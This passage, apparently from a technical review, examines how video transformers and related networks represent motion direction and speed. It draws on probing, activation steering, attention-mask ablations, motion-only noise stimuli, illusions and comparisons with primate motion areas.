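*Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) provides the most recent direct evidence on a factorized model. The test uses artificial clips in which a feature computed from single frames has the same expected activity at every time step. If a feature's activity varies with a temporal concept, the feature must therefore contain information from more than one frame. Such features were found in TimeSformer, VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, but not in DINOv2, an image encoder.

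TimeSformer therefore combines information across frames into internal features, but changing the temporal features had mixed effects on the three models' outputs. The study suggests that in some models the final classifier may do much of the temporal processing, possibly by combining static features from different times. For example, a classifier could label a movement as rightward because one feature places a recognisable ball on the left early in the clip and another places it on the right later. This would not work for a drifting field of random dots, because no single frame shows anything to locate.

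## Direction and speed inside trained video transformers

Features that combine several frames, like those found in TimeSformer, do not necessarily encode an object's direction or speed. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues looked for both at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026). Both encoders use joint attention, so extending the results to factorized models is an inference.

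### Probing with a rolling ball

Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball crossing a plain floor, seen from directly above. The clips cover 8 directions and 7 speeds, from 1 to 7 metres per second, with 7 random starting points for each combination. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts two thirds of a second.

At each layer, they averaged each clip's tokens into one vector and trained a linear probe on the resulting vectors. The direction probe predicts the sine and cosine of the angle, which avoids the jump from 360 degrees back to 0. Its score is R², the share of the variation its predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

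Probes could read speed from the earliest layers. They could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network, in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE V2. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to 85–95%. Joseph and colleagues call this depth the "Physics Emergence Zone". Probes for detecting shuffled clips also improved there, but probes for counting objects or labelling actions showed no such jump.

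Direction probes also improved at this depth on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos with several moving objects. But they explained no more than about a third of the variation in any object's velocity, so the main result depends on videos of a single ball on a plain floor.

The ball always looks the same, which also makes its speed easy to estimate without detecting its direction. A faster ball changes more of the picture between two frames, and separable filters within V-JEPA 2's tubelets could measure that change before the first attention layer. Speed information in early layers is therefore weak evidence that the model computes motion energy.

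A second set of 280 clips showed balls accelerating at five different rates. Probes could decode acceleration as early as velocity, so Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not derive acceleration from velocity. However, every ball started at rest, so its average speed over the clip was proportional to its acceleration. A probe that read only average speed would predict acceleration just as well.

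### From local signals to a global one

The early layers contain some information about direction, since a probe on the averaged tokens decoded it with moderate success. Probes on individual tokens did poorly in those layers, but in V-JEPA 2 Large, which has 24 layers, they improved sharply between layers 7 and 8.

Joseph and colleagues also trained probes on one half of the frame and tested them on the other. The probes transferred well only in layers after the same jump, so direction information in early layers is fragmented and tied to particular locations. In later layers, it appears in a similar form in tokens across the frame, most of which show only floor. It is clearest in the middle layers and weakens towards the output.

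### A ring of preferred directions

The MLPs at the end of the emergence zone contain many units whose activity varies smoothly with direction. Joseph and colleagues fitted each unit's activity y with

y = β₀ + β₁·cos θ + β₂·sin θ

where θ is the direction of motion. The angle at which the fitted curve peaks is the unit's preferred direction. Together the preferred directions covered the full 360 degrees, forming a ring. The first layer had no such organisation. Neurons in the brain's motion areas also have preferred directions that cover the full circle.

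Changing the activity along this ring did not reliably change the direction a probe read. To find out how widely information about direction was spread, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the part of the activity it used, and trained another on what was left. They could repeat this about 40 to 50 times in the emergence zone, and up to 80 times near the output, before probes could no longer read direction.

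The first probe decodes direction from only two dimensions, but the activity contains many partly redundant copies of the information, so direction remains readable until many more dimensions are removed. Each probe has two outputs and removes two dimensions, so 40 to 50 probes remove 80 to 100 dimensions. With a stricter definition of "unreadable", the count at layer 8 was 136 dimensions.

### Steering the direction that probes read

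Steering means changing a network's activity so that it represents a chosen value. Joseph and colleagues changed only the part of layer 8's activity that their direction probes used. The decoded direction came within 0.5 degrees of the target on average when they used all the probes, but was off by more than 80 degrees when they used only one.

The first figure is unsurprising because the method calculates the change that makes those same probes output the target. A stricter test used steering probes trained on 240 clips and a separate probe trained on 103 others. Before steering, the separate probe's output was 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Steering with 20 probes reduced this average error to 11.9 degrees, while steering with one to five left it above 50.

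Steering changes direction information that an independent probe can also read. The experiment did not measure any effect on V-JEPA 2's predictions, so it does not show that later layers use this information. The probes for impossible events do not seem to rely on it, since the dimensions they used overlapped with the direction dimensions by 7% to 13%, about what chance would produce.

Kim and colleagues cite *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) as evidence that direction can remain linearly decodable inside systems that combine a video encoder with a language model, even when the systems don't use it to answer.

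### Which attention links the masks remove

To find out how the network makes direction available, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby tokens in the emergence zone. Their clips had 8 time steps, each with a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. They set the blocked attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. The masks follow these rules:

- The **spatial mask** cuts every link between tokens no more than s patch widths apart, whatever the time between them. This includes links between the same location at different times.
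- The **temporal mask** cuts every link between tokens no more than t time steps apart, wherever they are in the frame. This includes all links within a time step.
- The **combined mask** uses both thresholds, but Joseph and colleagues do not specify whether it cuts links that are close in both space and time or links that are close in either.

The share of links cut in the table follows from these definitions. The share for the combined mask is based on the assumption that closeness in either space or time is enough.

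| Mask | Links cut | Direction R² | Direction R², single tokens | Possible or impossible | Still-image labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Spatial, s = 3 | 12% | 0.95 | 0.53 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Spatial, s = 7 | 47% | 0.93 | 0.30 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Temporal, t = 1 | 34% | 0.94 | 0.64 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Temporal, t = 3 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
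| Temporal, t = 6 | 97% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 50.8% | 25.6% |
| Combined, s = 3 and t = 1 | 42% | 0.14 | Below 0 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The study's main comparison is between the combined mask, which leaves R² at 0.14, and two single masks with larger thresholds, a spatial mask with s = 7 (R² = 0.93) and a temporal mask with t = 3 (R² = 0.83). The contrast is even greater at matching thresholds, where the spatial and temporal masks leave R² at 0.95 and 0.94.

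The combined mask probably cuts links that are close in either space or time, leaving only those between tokens far apart in both. If it cut only links that are close in both, it would remove fewer links than the spatial mask with s = 3, which had almost no effect on direction. The spatial mask alone also leaves links between distant locations at similar times, and the temporal mask alone also leaves links between nearby locations at widely separated times. Direction stays readable as long as one of these two kinds of link remains.

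Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction depends on local attention. However, the temporal mask with t = 6 cuts almost every link and still leaves R² at 0.80, so much of the direction information must already be present when tokens enter the emergence zone. The combined mask may do more harm because each token still receives a full-strength mixture of information, but only from distant places and times, which could overwrite the direction information it already carries.

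### What the masks imply for factorized attention

In a model with divided attention, the only direct links across time connect tokens at the same location. The spatial mask, as Joseph and colleagues define it, cuts all of these links even at its smallest threshold of 1, where direction R² was still 0.96. V-JEPA 2 therefore apparently doesn't need these links in the emergence zone. This inference assumes the written definition is correct, but the study's results table describes temporal links as "preserved" under the spatial mask.

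Two explanations are plausible. V-JEPA 2 may directly compare patches at different locations, in which case a factorized model would have to use the slower two-step route. Or the tubelets and early layers may already have collected most of the direction information, in which case a factorized model with tubelets might do nearly as well.

An ablation that kept only links within a frame and links across frames at the same location would test this more directly. A large fall in direction R² would show that V-JEPA 2 relies on the links that a factorized model lacks, but a model trained without those links might still learn to detect direction through a different mechanism.

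### Reading direction from position

An object's position can reveal where it is going, so a direction probe can succeed without any information about movement. Kim and colleagues found this problem with SigLIP on clips from Something-Something V2.

They also tried a readout that discards the tokens' positions in the frame by averaging each clip's tokens. They calculated the typical difference between these averages for clips and their mirror images, then used it to classify new clips as moving left or right. The table compares the two methods and also includes a linear probe that distinguishes forward from reversed clips. Chance accuracy is 50% in every case.

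| Encoder | Direction, linear probe | Direction, averaged tokens | Forward or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 97.4% | 49.0% | 65.3% |
| ViCLIP | 97.5% | 50.3% | 56.9% |
| VideoMAE | 95.7% | 79.3% | 65.1% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, large | 98.8% | 70.4% | 80.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, giant | 98.6% | 81.2% | 79.7% |

After averaging, SigLIP and ViCLIP fell to chance, while VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2.1 stayed well above it. The content of VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2.1 tokens therefore carries some direction information. ViCLIP fell to chance even though it has attention across frames, so such attention is not sufficient. The averaged readout is much cruder than a trained probe, and a token's content could encode position.

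The ball clips avoid the shortcut that Kim and colleagues found, because the ball starts at a random position in each clip. But its final position still reveals much about its direction. Starting points lie within 2 metres of the centre in each dimension, and a ball moving at 4 metres per second travels 2.5 metres between the first and last frames. At that speed or faster, a ball moving directly right always ends to the right of the centre. Over all seven speeds, a linear readout of the final position alone would predict direction with an R² of about 0.60, provided the ball stays in view.

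The measured R² of 0.97 is much higher, so the network probably uses more than the final position. Comparing the first and last positions would give the direction exactly. This comparison is a computation across time, but it requires only locating the object twice, not computing motion energy.

Position could also produce some of the ring tuning. A unit that responds to a ball on the right of the frame late in the clip will be active mostly for rightward motion, and a cosine curve will fit its responses reasonably well. Joseph and colleagues fitted each unit separately at every location and time step, then kept its best fit within each range of preferred directions. This selection makes such cases more likely to appear in the results.

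### How well the parallel with V1 and MT holds

Joseph and colleagues compare their results with the brain's pathway from V1 to MT. Two of their findings fit this comparison: the units' preferred directions cover the full circle, and the direction signal starts out local and becomes less dependent on position. This dependence falls further than in the standard model of MT, though, where neurons average over nearby positions and not over the whole frame.

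Joseph and colleagues link early speed information to "speed-sensitive motion energy", but this fits poorly with speed appearing before direction, because motion energy units are directional from the start. For example, *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (2026) measured the preferred direction of each unit in the first stage of a network built on motion energy, using small drifting gratings in 12 directions and 64 combinations of spatial and temporal frequency.

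A single V1-like unit measures speed poorly, and in the two-stage model, units tuned to a consistent velocity appear only later, in MT. A network that followed this model would have local direction signals before reliable speed signals. Early speed information without clear direction looks more like a measure of how much the picture has changed.

Early layers could still contain motion energy that the probes read badly, since probes on averaged tokens had only moderate success. But if every location represented rightward energy in the same way, averaging would preserve the signal, and the probes should have read direction easily. Any early motion energy would therefore have to be weak or represented differently at different locations.

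Joseph and colleagues did not test for quadrature pairs, opponency or reverse phi, the signatures that would help most in identifying motion energy. When they removed direction information step by step, probe accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern, which they attribute to paired sine and cosine features. These are the sine and cosine of the direction of motion, whereas a quadrature pair follows the sine and cosine of a grating's position as it drifts. Cosine tuning cannot establish opponency either, because that test requires two opposite motions at once and every clip had only one ball.

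*IRIS* (2026) applies a similar test to orientation in still images. It shows image transformers patterns at different phases and combines the responses using the energy model. It does this for single coordinates of the residual stream, MLP units, and features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activity into a larger set of rarely active features. The same method with drifting gratings could test for motion energy.

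More direct comparisons with MT have also been inconclusive. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity from V-JEPA 2's features and searched for still images that would strongly activate MT. The images contained streaks and converging lines, like a photograph of something moving fast. Because the images were still, the experiment could not separate a response to real movement from a response to the appearance of movement.

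### Camera motion

Camera movement shifts the whole picture, so a network can detect it without following any object. Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 to answer 15 yes-or-no questions about real videos, such as whether the camera pans left. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" clip higher than a random "no" clip, with 50% expected by chance.

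The average was 91.0% for V-JEPA 2 Large, 90.2% for V-JEPA 2 Giant and 93.8% for VideoMAE V2 Giant. Probes usually did best 60% to 70% of the way through the network, but much of the information was readable after 20%. The ball's direction became reliably readable later, about a third of the way through. This may be because a camera movement affects every token, so the signal survives averaging even when each token has only local information.

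High scores on these questions do not guarantee that a probe can distinguish opposite directions. If one in ten of the "no" clips for "pans left" showed a camera panning right, a probe that detected panning perfectly but could not distinguish left from right would still have an AUC of 95%. In validation, the actual scores for panning left and right ranged from 95.9% to 98.1%.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fovea-JEPA*, used a stricter comparison. They trained classifiers on frozen V-JEPA 2.1 features, with and without reversed copies of the clips. Each reversed copy had the opposite direction label, so a classifier had to use the order of the frames to label both versions correctly. Overall accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, but the effect varied with the type of movement:

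| Camera movement | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Roll (turning around the line of sight) | +4.0 |
| Dolly (moving forwards or backwards) | +1.2 |
| Truck (moving sideways) | −3.1 |
| Tilt (turning up or down) | −3.8 |

The same training improved results for VGGT, a network designed to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, on every type of movement. Shi and colleagues infer that V-JEPA 2.1 underrepresents some geometric information. The evidence for any particular type of movement is weak because the changes are small and the study does not report how much the results for each type varied between runs.

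Musa and colleagues also tried to steer camera motion in V-JEPA 2 Large. They chose two moments in one clip and moved between the model's representations of them, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the moments in between. At each step they found the real moment whose representation was most similar. The curved path gave a smoother sequence of frames and stayed closer to the real representations.

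The method largely guarantees the second result, because the curve passes through those representations. The experiment also moves only between points in the same clip and does not turn a leftward pan into a rightward one, so it provides little evidence about whether the network has a direction signal that researchers can control.

In some clips with steady camera movement, the representations oscillated over time. This resembles the behaviour of a quadrature pair, but Musa and colleagues suggest a more general cause. If the similarity between two moments depends mainly on the time between them, the main patterns of variation naturally look like sine waves. They do not determine which explanation is correct.

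Camera-motion information can also fade before a network's output. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) probed the vision encoder of the video-language model Qwen2.5-VL for this information. Probe accuracy was highest in a fairly early layer and then declined, much as direction information fades in V-JEPA 2. The study suggests that later layers favour information that is easier to relate to language.

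### What is known about factorized models

We found no comparable probe of direction or speed for TimeSformer, the factorized versions of ViViT or factorized video generators, although one may exist. Most of the available evidence consists of attention maps, which show where a model puts its attention weights.

Bertasius and colleagues made attention maps for TimeSformer on Something-Something V2. The model attended to the hand when it was visible and to the object alone when it was not. The maps show that TimeSformer selects relevant parts of the picture, but they don't show how it represents the movement of those parts.

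*Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) mapped temporal attention in a small model with TimeSformer's divided attention, trained on the video game Pong. In the maps, a wave-like pattern moves back through the model's memory as time passes. Heads that kept attending to the same past moments would produce this pattern. The study did not compare the pattern with the ball's direction or speed.

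Several studies of video generators use temporal attention to copy movement from one video to another. *AnimateZero* (2023) explains that in AnimateDiff, a factorized generator, temporal attention works separately at each location. *MotionMatcher* (2025) reports that such attention maps capture detailed object movements, and *MotionMaster* (2024) finds that they combine camera and object motion. Neither result shows that the maps encode direction, because the attention weight between two frames at one location could change in the same way whichever side an object arrived from.

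*Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) found that, in video diffusion transformers, heads that mainly attend across frames matched the movement of objects and backgrounds better than heads that mainly attend within a frame. *Moaw* (2026) looked for camera motion in the features of a generator retrained to perceive movement. It plotted 40 clips showing four types of camera motion, and the first five features it examined did not clearly separate the types.

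Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, found that an object's direction in natural clips could be decoded more accurately from video networks than from networks that process single images. The video networks may have included a factorized model, as the paper cites TimeSformer as an example, but it reports only the group's results, so TimeSformer's own accuracy is unknown.

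TimeSformer would be informative to test with the ball clips. It has no tubelets, so it cannot compare frames before its first temporal step. If speed became readable immediately after that step and direction only several layers later, the order found in V-JEPA 2 would not depend on tubelets or joint attention.

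## Tests with stimuli that carry only motion

A probe can read a ball's direction from the ball's position, and a classifier can label many actions from the scenery. Good results on ordinary video therefore do not show that a network measures motion. Vision scientists avoid this problem with videos in which each frame looks like noise, but dots that move together form a visible shape when the video plays. Psychologists call this effect grouping by common fate.

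### How the stimuli remove appearance

Researchers can make motion-only videos from ordinary footage by using its optical flow to move a noise pattern. In *dense noise*, every pixel has a random colour. *Random-dot* videos use a few hundred dots on a plain background, and each dot jumps to a random place after a few frames.

Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, made dense-noise versions of 13,320 clips showing 101 actions. To check that single noise frames contained no useful information, they trained an image network on individual frames. It identified 65.6% of actions from ordinary frames and 1.1% from noise frames, which is about chance. It identified 29.4% from colour-coded pictures of the optical flow, because a flow field shows the outline of a moving person.

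Removing appearance does not always force a network to detect direction. If a person moves in front of a static noise background, a network can find the person's outline just from which pixels change. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in its videos of hidden words and objects. Noise inside the hidden shape moves one way and noise outside it moves the opposite way at the same speed. Pixels change equally often in both regions, so a space-time separable filter responds equally to both, and only the direction of motion reveals the shape.

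Six people identified 98% of the hidden content in the 451 videos. Upadhyay and colleagues also tested 29 systems that answer questions about video, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none gave a correct answer. Such systems typically extract features from each frame before combining them, so this result is weak evidence about joint or factorized attention. Newer systems may do better.

The systems could recognise many of the shapes once another program had found the motion. When the researchers used a classical optical flow method to draw the boundaries between moving regions onto the frames, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 59.1% and that of Qwen2-VL, a smaller open model, to 51.5%.

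### Forty optical flow networks and one motion energy model

Tangemann and colleagues compared 40 trained versions of optical flow networks with Simoncelli and Heeger's motion energy model. Each model estimated the motion in a video and passed its estimates to a small segmentation network trained to mark the pixels of the moving object. The researchers used the same segmentation network design for every motion estimator but trained it separately for each one on 901 realistic computer-generated videos, keeping the estimator's weights fixed.

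They then tested the combinations on new videos and on random-dot versions of them, with 500 dots that each lasted 8 frames. None of the segmentation networks had trained on dots. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Motion estimator | Ordinary video | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion energy | 0.759 | 0.600 |
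| GMFlow, best version on dots | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowNet2 SD | 0.828 | 0.377 |
| RAFT, best version on dots | 0.886 | 0.132 |
| FlowFormer++, best version on ordinary video | 0.908 | 0.092 |

The networks that were most accurate on ordinary video were among the least accurate on dots. GMFlow and FlowFormer++ are transformers, but they match features between two frames and have no separate temporal step, so their results do not show how factorized attention would perform.

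The motion energy model uses nine frames, which might have given it an advantage. To check this, Tangemann and colleagues gave flow networks the same nine frames and computed the flow from the middle frame to each of the others. Scores on ordinary video mostly improved, but the best score on dots was only 0.221. A more sophisticated segmentation network, which took its flow from RAFT, scored 0.838 on ordinary video and 0.026 on dots.

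In a related test, twelve people watched a shape made of moving dots for one second, then chose between two shapes. They had to separate the shape from its background and remember it. Every flow-based model did worse than people, and many were near chance. The motion energy model did about as well as the best participants.

People also have to group the dots after detecting their motion. *GenMatter* (2026) describes a model that groups moving dots into particles and larger clusters. The model accounted for 86% of the variation in people's judgements about which dots belonged to objects, while two variants without this full hierarchy accounted for 35% and 41%. A network could therefore detect the motion of random dots but still fail the test because it groups them poorly.

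### The same architecture with learned weights

The motion energy model in this comparison is a small convolutional network whose weights come from a model of neurons. Tangemann and colleagues also trained those weights on ordinary video. The table shows four of the combinations they tried. V1 and MT are the model's two stages.

| Weights of the motion model | Ordinary video | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
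| All original | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| Original V1 filters, adjusted MT weights | 0.776 | 0.563 |
| Adjusted V1 filters, MT stage learned from scratch | 0.827 | 0.395 |
| Both stages learned from scratch | 0.593 | 0.027 |

Training from scratch produced a network that worked moderately well on ordinary video but failed almost completely on dots, even though suitable weights existed. An architecture that can compute motion energy therefore does not necessarily learn to do so, and a video transformer's failure on dots is only weak evidence that its attention pattern prevents it from detecting motion.

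Segmenting dots successfully doesn't prove that a model computes motion energy either. The defining step of motion energy is squaring and adding a quadrature pair. When the researchers replaced the squaring in the V1 stage with ReLU, a function that passes positive values and blocks negative ones, the score on dots fell only from 0.600 to 0.536. Replacing the square in the MT stage raised the score slightly, from 0.600 to 0.609.

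Normalization, which divides responses by the activity of other filters, mattered much more. Without it, the score on dots was 0.018, although the score on ordinary video also fell sharply, to 0.400. Removing the averaging over nearby positions raised the score on ordinary video to 0.801 but lowered the score on dots to 0.421. A single dot gives a sparse, ambiguous signal, so combining signals from several dots probably helps.

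### Recognising actions without appearance

In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) tested whether people and networks could recognise actions in noise after learning them only from ordinary video. The five actions were push-ups, pull-ups, lunges, jumping jacks and swinging on a swing. Twenty-two people saw four labelled examples of each action, then identified the actions in ordinary clips, dense noise and random dots.

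The researchers also built a network with two pathways. One processes the picture, and the other processes optical flow from a classical method that involves no learning. A "coherence gate" weakens the flow wherever neighbouring directions disagree. For each pixel it averages the flow directions in a 9 by 9 window, treating each direction as an arrow of length 1:

c = length of (1/81) · Σ n

where n is the arrow at each pixel in the window. If all the arrows point the same way, c is 1, while 81 unrelated directions give an average of about 0.1. The gate removes flow where c is below 0.30, which suppresses dots that flicker at random.

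The table shows accuracy, with 20% expected by chance. All the networks trained on ordinary video only.

| People or model | Ordinary video | Dense noise | Random dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Two-pathway model | 94.8% | 68.4% | 64.3% |
| Picture pathway only | 95.5% | 24.9% | 19.7% |
| Flow pathway only | 76.9% | 67.6% | 60.9% |
| Two pathways, no coherence gate | 96.4% | 60.7% | 33.5% |
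| Motion energy instead of gated flow | 94.6% | 66.8% | 24.5% |
| TimeSformer | 93.9% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| MViTv2 | 100.0% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| DINOv3, averaged over frames | 80.7% | 24.1% | 20.3% |

The flow pathway accounts for nearly all of the two-pathway model's success on noise and dots, while the picture pathway mainly helps with ordinary video. But this ablation also changes how much of the video the model receives. The flow pathway uses motion computed between consecutive frames. The picture pathway receives only one frame in five, so it would have to detect motion across larger jumps.

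Motion energy did well on dense noise but was close to chance on random dots, which seems to contradict the segmentation results. The coherence gate may explain the difference, because Kumar and Giese replaced both the flow and the gate when they tested motion energy, and optical flow without the gate also did poorly on dots. Their background dots also appear and disappear at random places, which creates motion energy in many directions.

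The two-pathway model recognises actions in noise without motion energy filters. If a video transformer did equally well, it could be using a method closer to optical flow.

### TimeSformer and MViTv2 on noise

Kumar and Giese do not specify which version of TimeSformer they used. If it was the standard version, with divided attention, it was the only factorized model in these tests. Its average accuracy on the two motion-only sets was 22.2%, the same as DINOv3, an image encoder that cannot compare frames. MViTv2 can compare displaced patches directly because it uses joint attention, over a progressively smaller set of tokens, but it did only slightly better. Direct comparison therefore gave little or no advantage in these tests.

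Sparse frame sampling could explain much of TimeSformer's failure. Each random dot lasts 8 frames. If TimeSformer received one frame in 32, as its standard version does, no dot would have appeared in more than one sampled frame, and the input would have contained no usable motion. Even with one frame in five, each dot would have appeared in at most two.

People need closely spaced frames too. In Upadhyay and colleagues' hidden-shape test, human accuracy was 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and zero at 1. Sampling one frame in 32 from a 30-frame-per-second video gives about one frame per second, so a fair test of TimeSformer would use consecutive frames or dots that last much longer.

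Both transformers were also pretrained on Kinetics, which may have done little to develop motion features that work without recognisable objects.

### Networks trained on motion-only video

Training on noise makes it easier to separate the limits of an architecture from the effects of training on ordinary video. Ilic and colleagues trained 11 video networks on dense noise as well as ordinary clips. They also tested the networks on a smaller set of five actions, and ten people took the same test after seeing labelled noise examples.

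| Model | 101 actions, ordinary | 101 actions, noise | 5 actions, ordinary | 5 actions, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MViT | 82.9% | 39.8% | 95.1% | 22.2% |
| X3D-M | 81.5% | 58.2% | 98.8% | 71.5% |
| E2S-X3D | 85.7% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 90.8% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 98.9% | 89.8% |

MViT, the predecessor of MViTv2, also uses joint attention. Its 39.8% accuracy on 101 actions is far above the 1% chance level, so a joint video transformer can learn to recognise actions even when single frames are uninformative. Its accuracy on five actions is almost exactly at chance, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. The five actions are easy to confuse, but the additional training on them may also have failed.

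X3D-M is a convolutional network, and E2S-X3D adds a second pathway that receives optical flow from RAFT. When Ilic and colleagues gave both pathways ordinary frames, accuracy on the 101 noise actions fell by 30.7 points. The second pathway therefore helps because it receives flow, not merely because it makes the network larger.

The success of E2S-X3D also shows that RAFT's failure on random dots does not extend to all motion-only stimuli. RAFT's flow was useful in dense noise but led to very poor segmentation of sparse dots. Dense noise gives every small region a distinctive pattern to match, whereas most of a random-dot frame is empty.

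Ilic and colleagues conclude that none of the tested networks learned optical flow or an equally descriptive representation. The lower scores support this only indirectly, because the researchers did not examine the networks' internal activity. A network that computes local motion well could still score lower if it combines that motion poorly across the frame.

Upadhyay and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, which has joint attention, to decide whether a noise video contained a hidden shape. Its accuracy stayed near chance (50%). They attribute this to an architecture that cannot extract motion, but suitable two-frame tubelets can detect direction even without attention.

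The training may have failed. After 80 passes through a set of 100 videos, V-JEPA 2 classified only 52.3% of those same videos correctly, although a network of its size can usually memorise so few examples even when they follow no general rule. The input may also have lost important detail. If the researchers shrank their 960 by 540 pixel frames to V-JEPA 2's 256 by 256 pixels, noise specks one to three pixels wide would have become less than one pixel wide.

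DINOv3 also stayed near 50%, but its result is easier to explain. The researchers averaged its features across frames, which discards the order of the frames, and each frame on its own contained only noise. V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3 scored similarly, although only V-JEPA 2 could have solved the task with suitable weights.

None of these studies trained a factorized model on motion-only video. Training TimeSformer on consecutive frames of opposing noise would test whether it can learn the direction-selective calculation that its architecture permits.

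### Illusory motion in still images

Illusions can reveal whether a network makes the same mistakes as people. *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* tested ten motion estimators on Rotating Snakes, a still pattern of coloured rings that seem to turn. Small eye movements help trigger the illusion, so the tests included sequences in which the whole image shifted by 15 to 120 pixels. Control images, which do not seem to rotate, had the same colours in a different order.

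The score measured how closely each model's predicted flow matched the rotation that people report. Most models' flow had no consistent relation to the reported rotation, although nearly all the models correctly detected real rotation. A network called Dual matched the reports best, especially after small shifts, but its flow was patchy, and it often predicted rotation in the wrong direction for red and green versions of the pattern.

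Dual has two pathways, one that applies motion energy filters to brightness and another that first extracts more complex features from colour video. A transformer module then repeatedly combines their outputs across the image. The module's attention comes after the motion filters, so it differs from the joint or factorized attention of a general video transformer.

The researchers read out Dual's motion estimate at several stages. The brightness pathway alone produced almost no illusory rotation, even after the transformer module. Adding the other pathway produced some rotation, and repeated processing strengthened it. When they retrained Dual with either pathway removed, its match to human perception fell substantially, so the illusion depends on both.

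Training data also mattered. Dual largely lost the illusion when its training data included neither textureless objects nor objects with shiny or transparent surfaces, although it could still detect real rotation. But data alone do not explain the result, because RAFT and ME-Attention (a similar network without the second pathway) still matched people much less well after training on Dual's full data.

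Rotating Snakes is a poor test for motion energy because several models with motion energy filters did not reproduce it. Reverse phi is a better test because the motion energy model predicts it directly. ME-Attention reproduced reverse phi in earlier work. ME-Attention and Dual also separated the centre from the surround in the Ouchi illusion, where a patch of stripes or checks seems to slide over its background. The study did not test any general-purpose video transformer.

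### Predicting the responses of neurons

Researchers can also compare networks with the brain by using a network's features to predict how neurons respond to video. For *STSBench*, Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,244 neurons in the motion areas MT and MST while two macaques watched about 4,500 natural clips. Each clip had five frames and lasted a fifth of a second.

Convolutional networks trained directly on the neural recordings predicted responses to new clips best, ahead of a bank of hand-designed motion filters and networks trained to label actions or estimate the viewer's own movement. Performance improved with depth up to five layers. In the network trained on Kinetics, early layers predicted the neurons' responses better than later ones, which suggests that MT and MST respond more to basic visual features than to categories of action.

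Trepka and colleagues also examined a one-layer network. Ten of its 32 filters resembled small drifting gratings, like the filters in the first stage of a motion energy model. Others included filters for rotation and for things appearing or disappearing. They did not analyse the circuits in the more accurate five-layer network, so its success does not show which algorithm it uses. The comparison included no video transformers.

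A network can be accurate at a motion task without resembling the brain's motion areas. Layton and Steinmetz (2024), in *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, trained convolutional networks to estimate an observer's movement from flow fields. They compared these networks with a simpler model that represents the activity of MT neurons as a sum of non-negative parts. The simpler model was much less accurate when the observer moved and turned at once, but its units were tuned more like neurons in the dorsal part of MST.

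Dunnhofer and colleagues compared networks with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area usually associated with object recognition. They recorded from 131 sites while two macaques watched 300-millisecond natural clips. Image networks explained much of the early response, from about 90 to 180 milliseconds. Video networks predicted the late response, from about 480 to 570 milliseconds, modestly better than image networks did.

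The researchers then trained decoders to read an object's direction from ordinary clips and tested them on dense-noise versions. Decoders that used IT activity still worked, but those that used video networks fell to chance. The researchers again reported the video networks' results only as a group.

This is strong evidence that IT represents direction similarly with and without recognisable objects. It is weaker evidence that the networks contain no direction signal for noise, because they could represent the same direction differently in the two kinds of video. Training a new decoder on the networks' responses to noise would show whether the signal is missing or takes a different form.

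## Matching points from frame to frame

A motion energy filter detects movement at one place but does not identify what moved. Many computer vision systems instead look for correspondences, which are pairs of image points in different frames that show the same physical point.

### Scoring the candidates

A matching system finds a point from one frame in the next by comparing a feature vector that describes the point with the vector at every candidate location, usually with a dot product. The resulting set of scores is called a *cost volume*, although a high score normally means a good match.

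Suppose a ball is in column 2 of a row of five patches, and its feature vector is (2, 1). In the next frame, the ball has moved to column 4.

| Column in the next frame | Content | Feature vector | Score | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grass | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Grass | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Shadow | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Ball | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.91 |
| 5 | Grass | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.02 |

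The highest score is in column 4, so the ball has moved two patches to the right. The average of the column numbers, weighted by softmax, is similar, at 3.9. But if an identical ball appears in column 1, columns 1 and 4 both score 5, and the average becomes 2.5, where there is no ball.

Attention performs the same comparison between queries and keys. Patrick and colleagues point out that joint attention computes a cost volume as an intermediate result, then collapses it when summing the value vectors. For two frames of 196 patches each, the cost volume contains 196² = 38,416 scores. The temporal step of a divided model computes only the 196 scores that link each location to the same location in the other frame.

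### Where matching and motion energy fail
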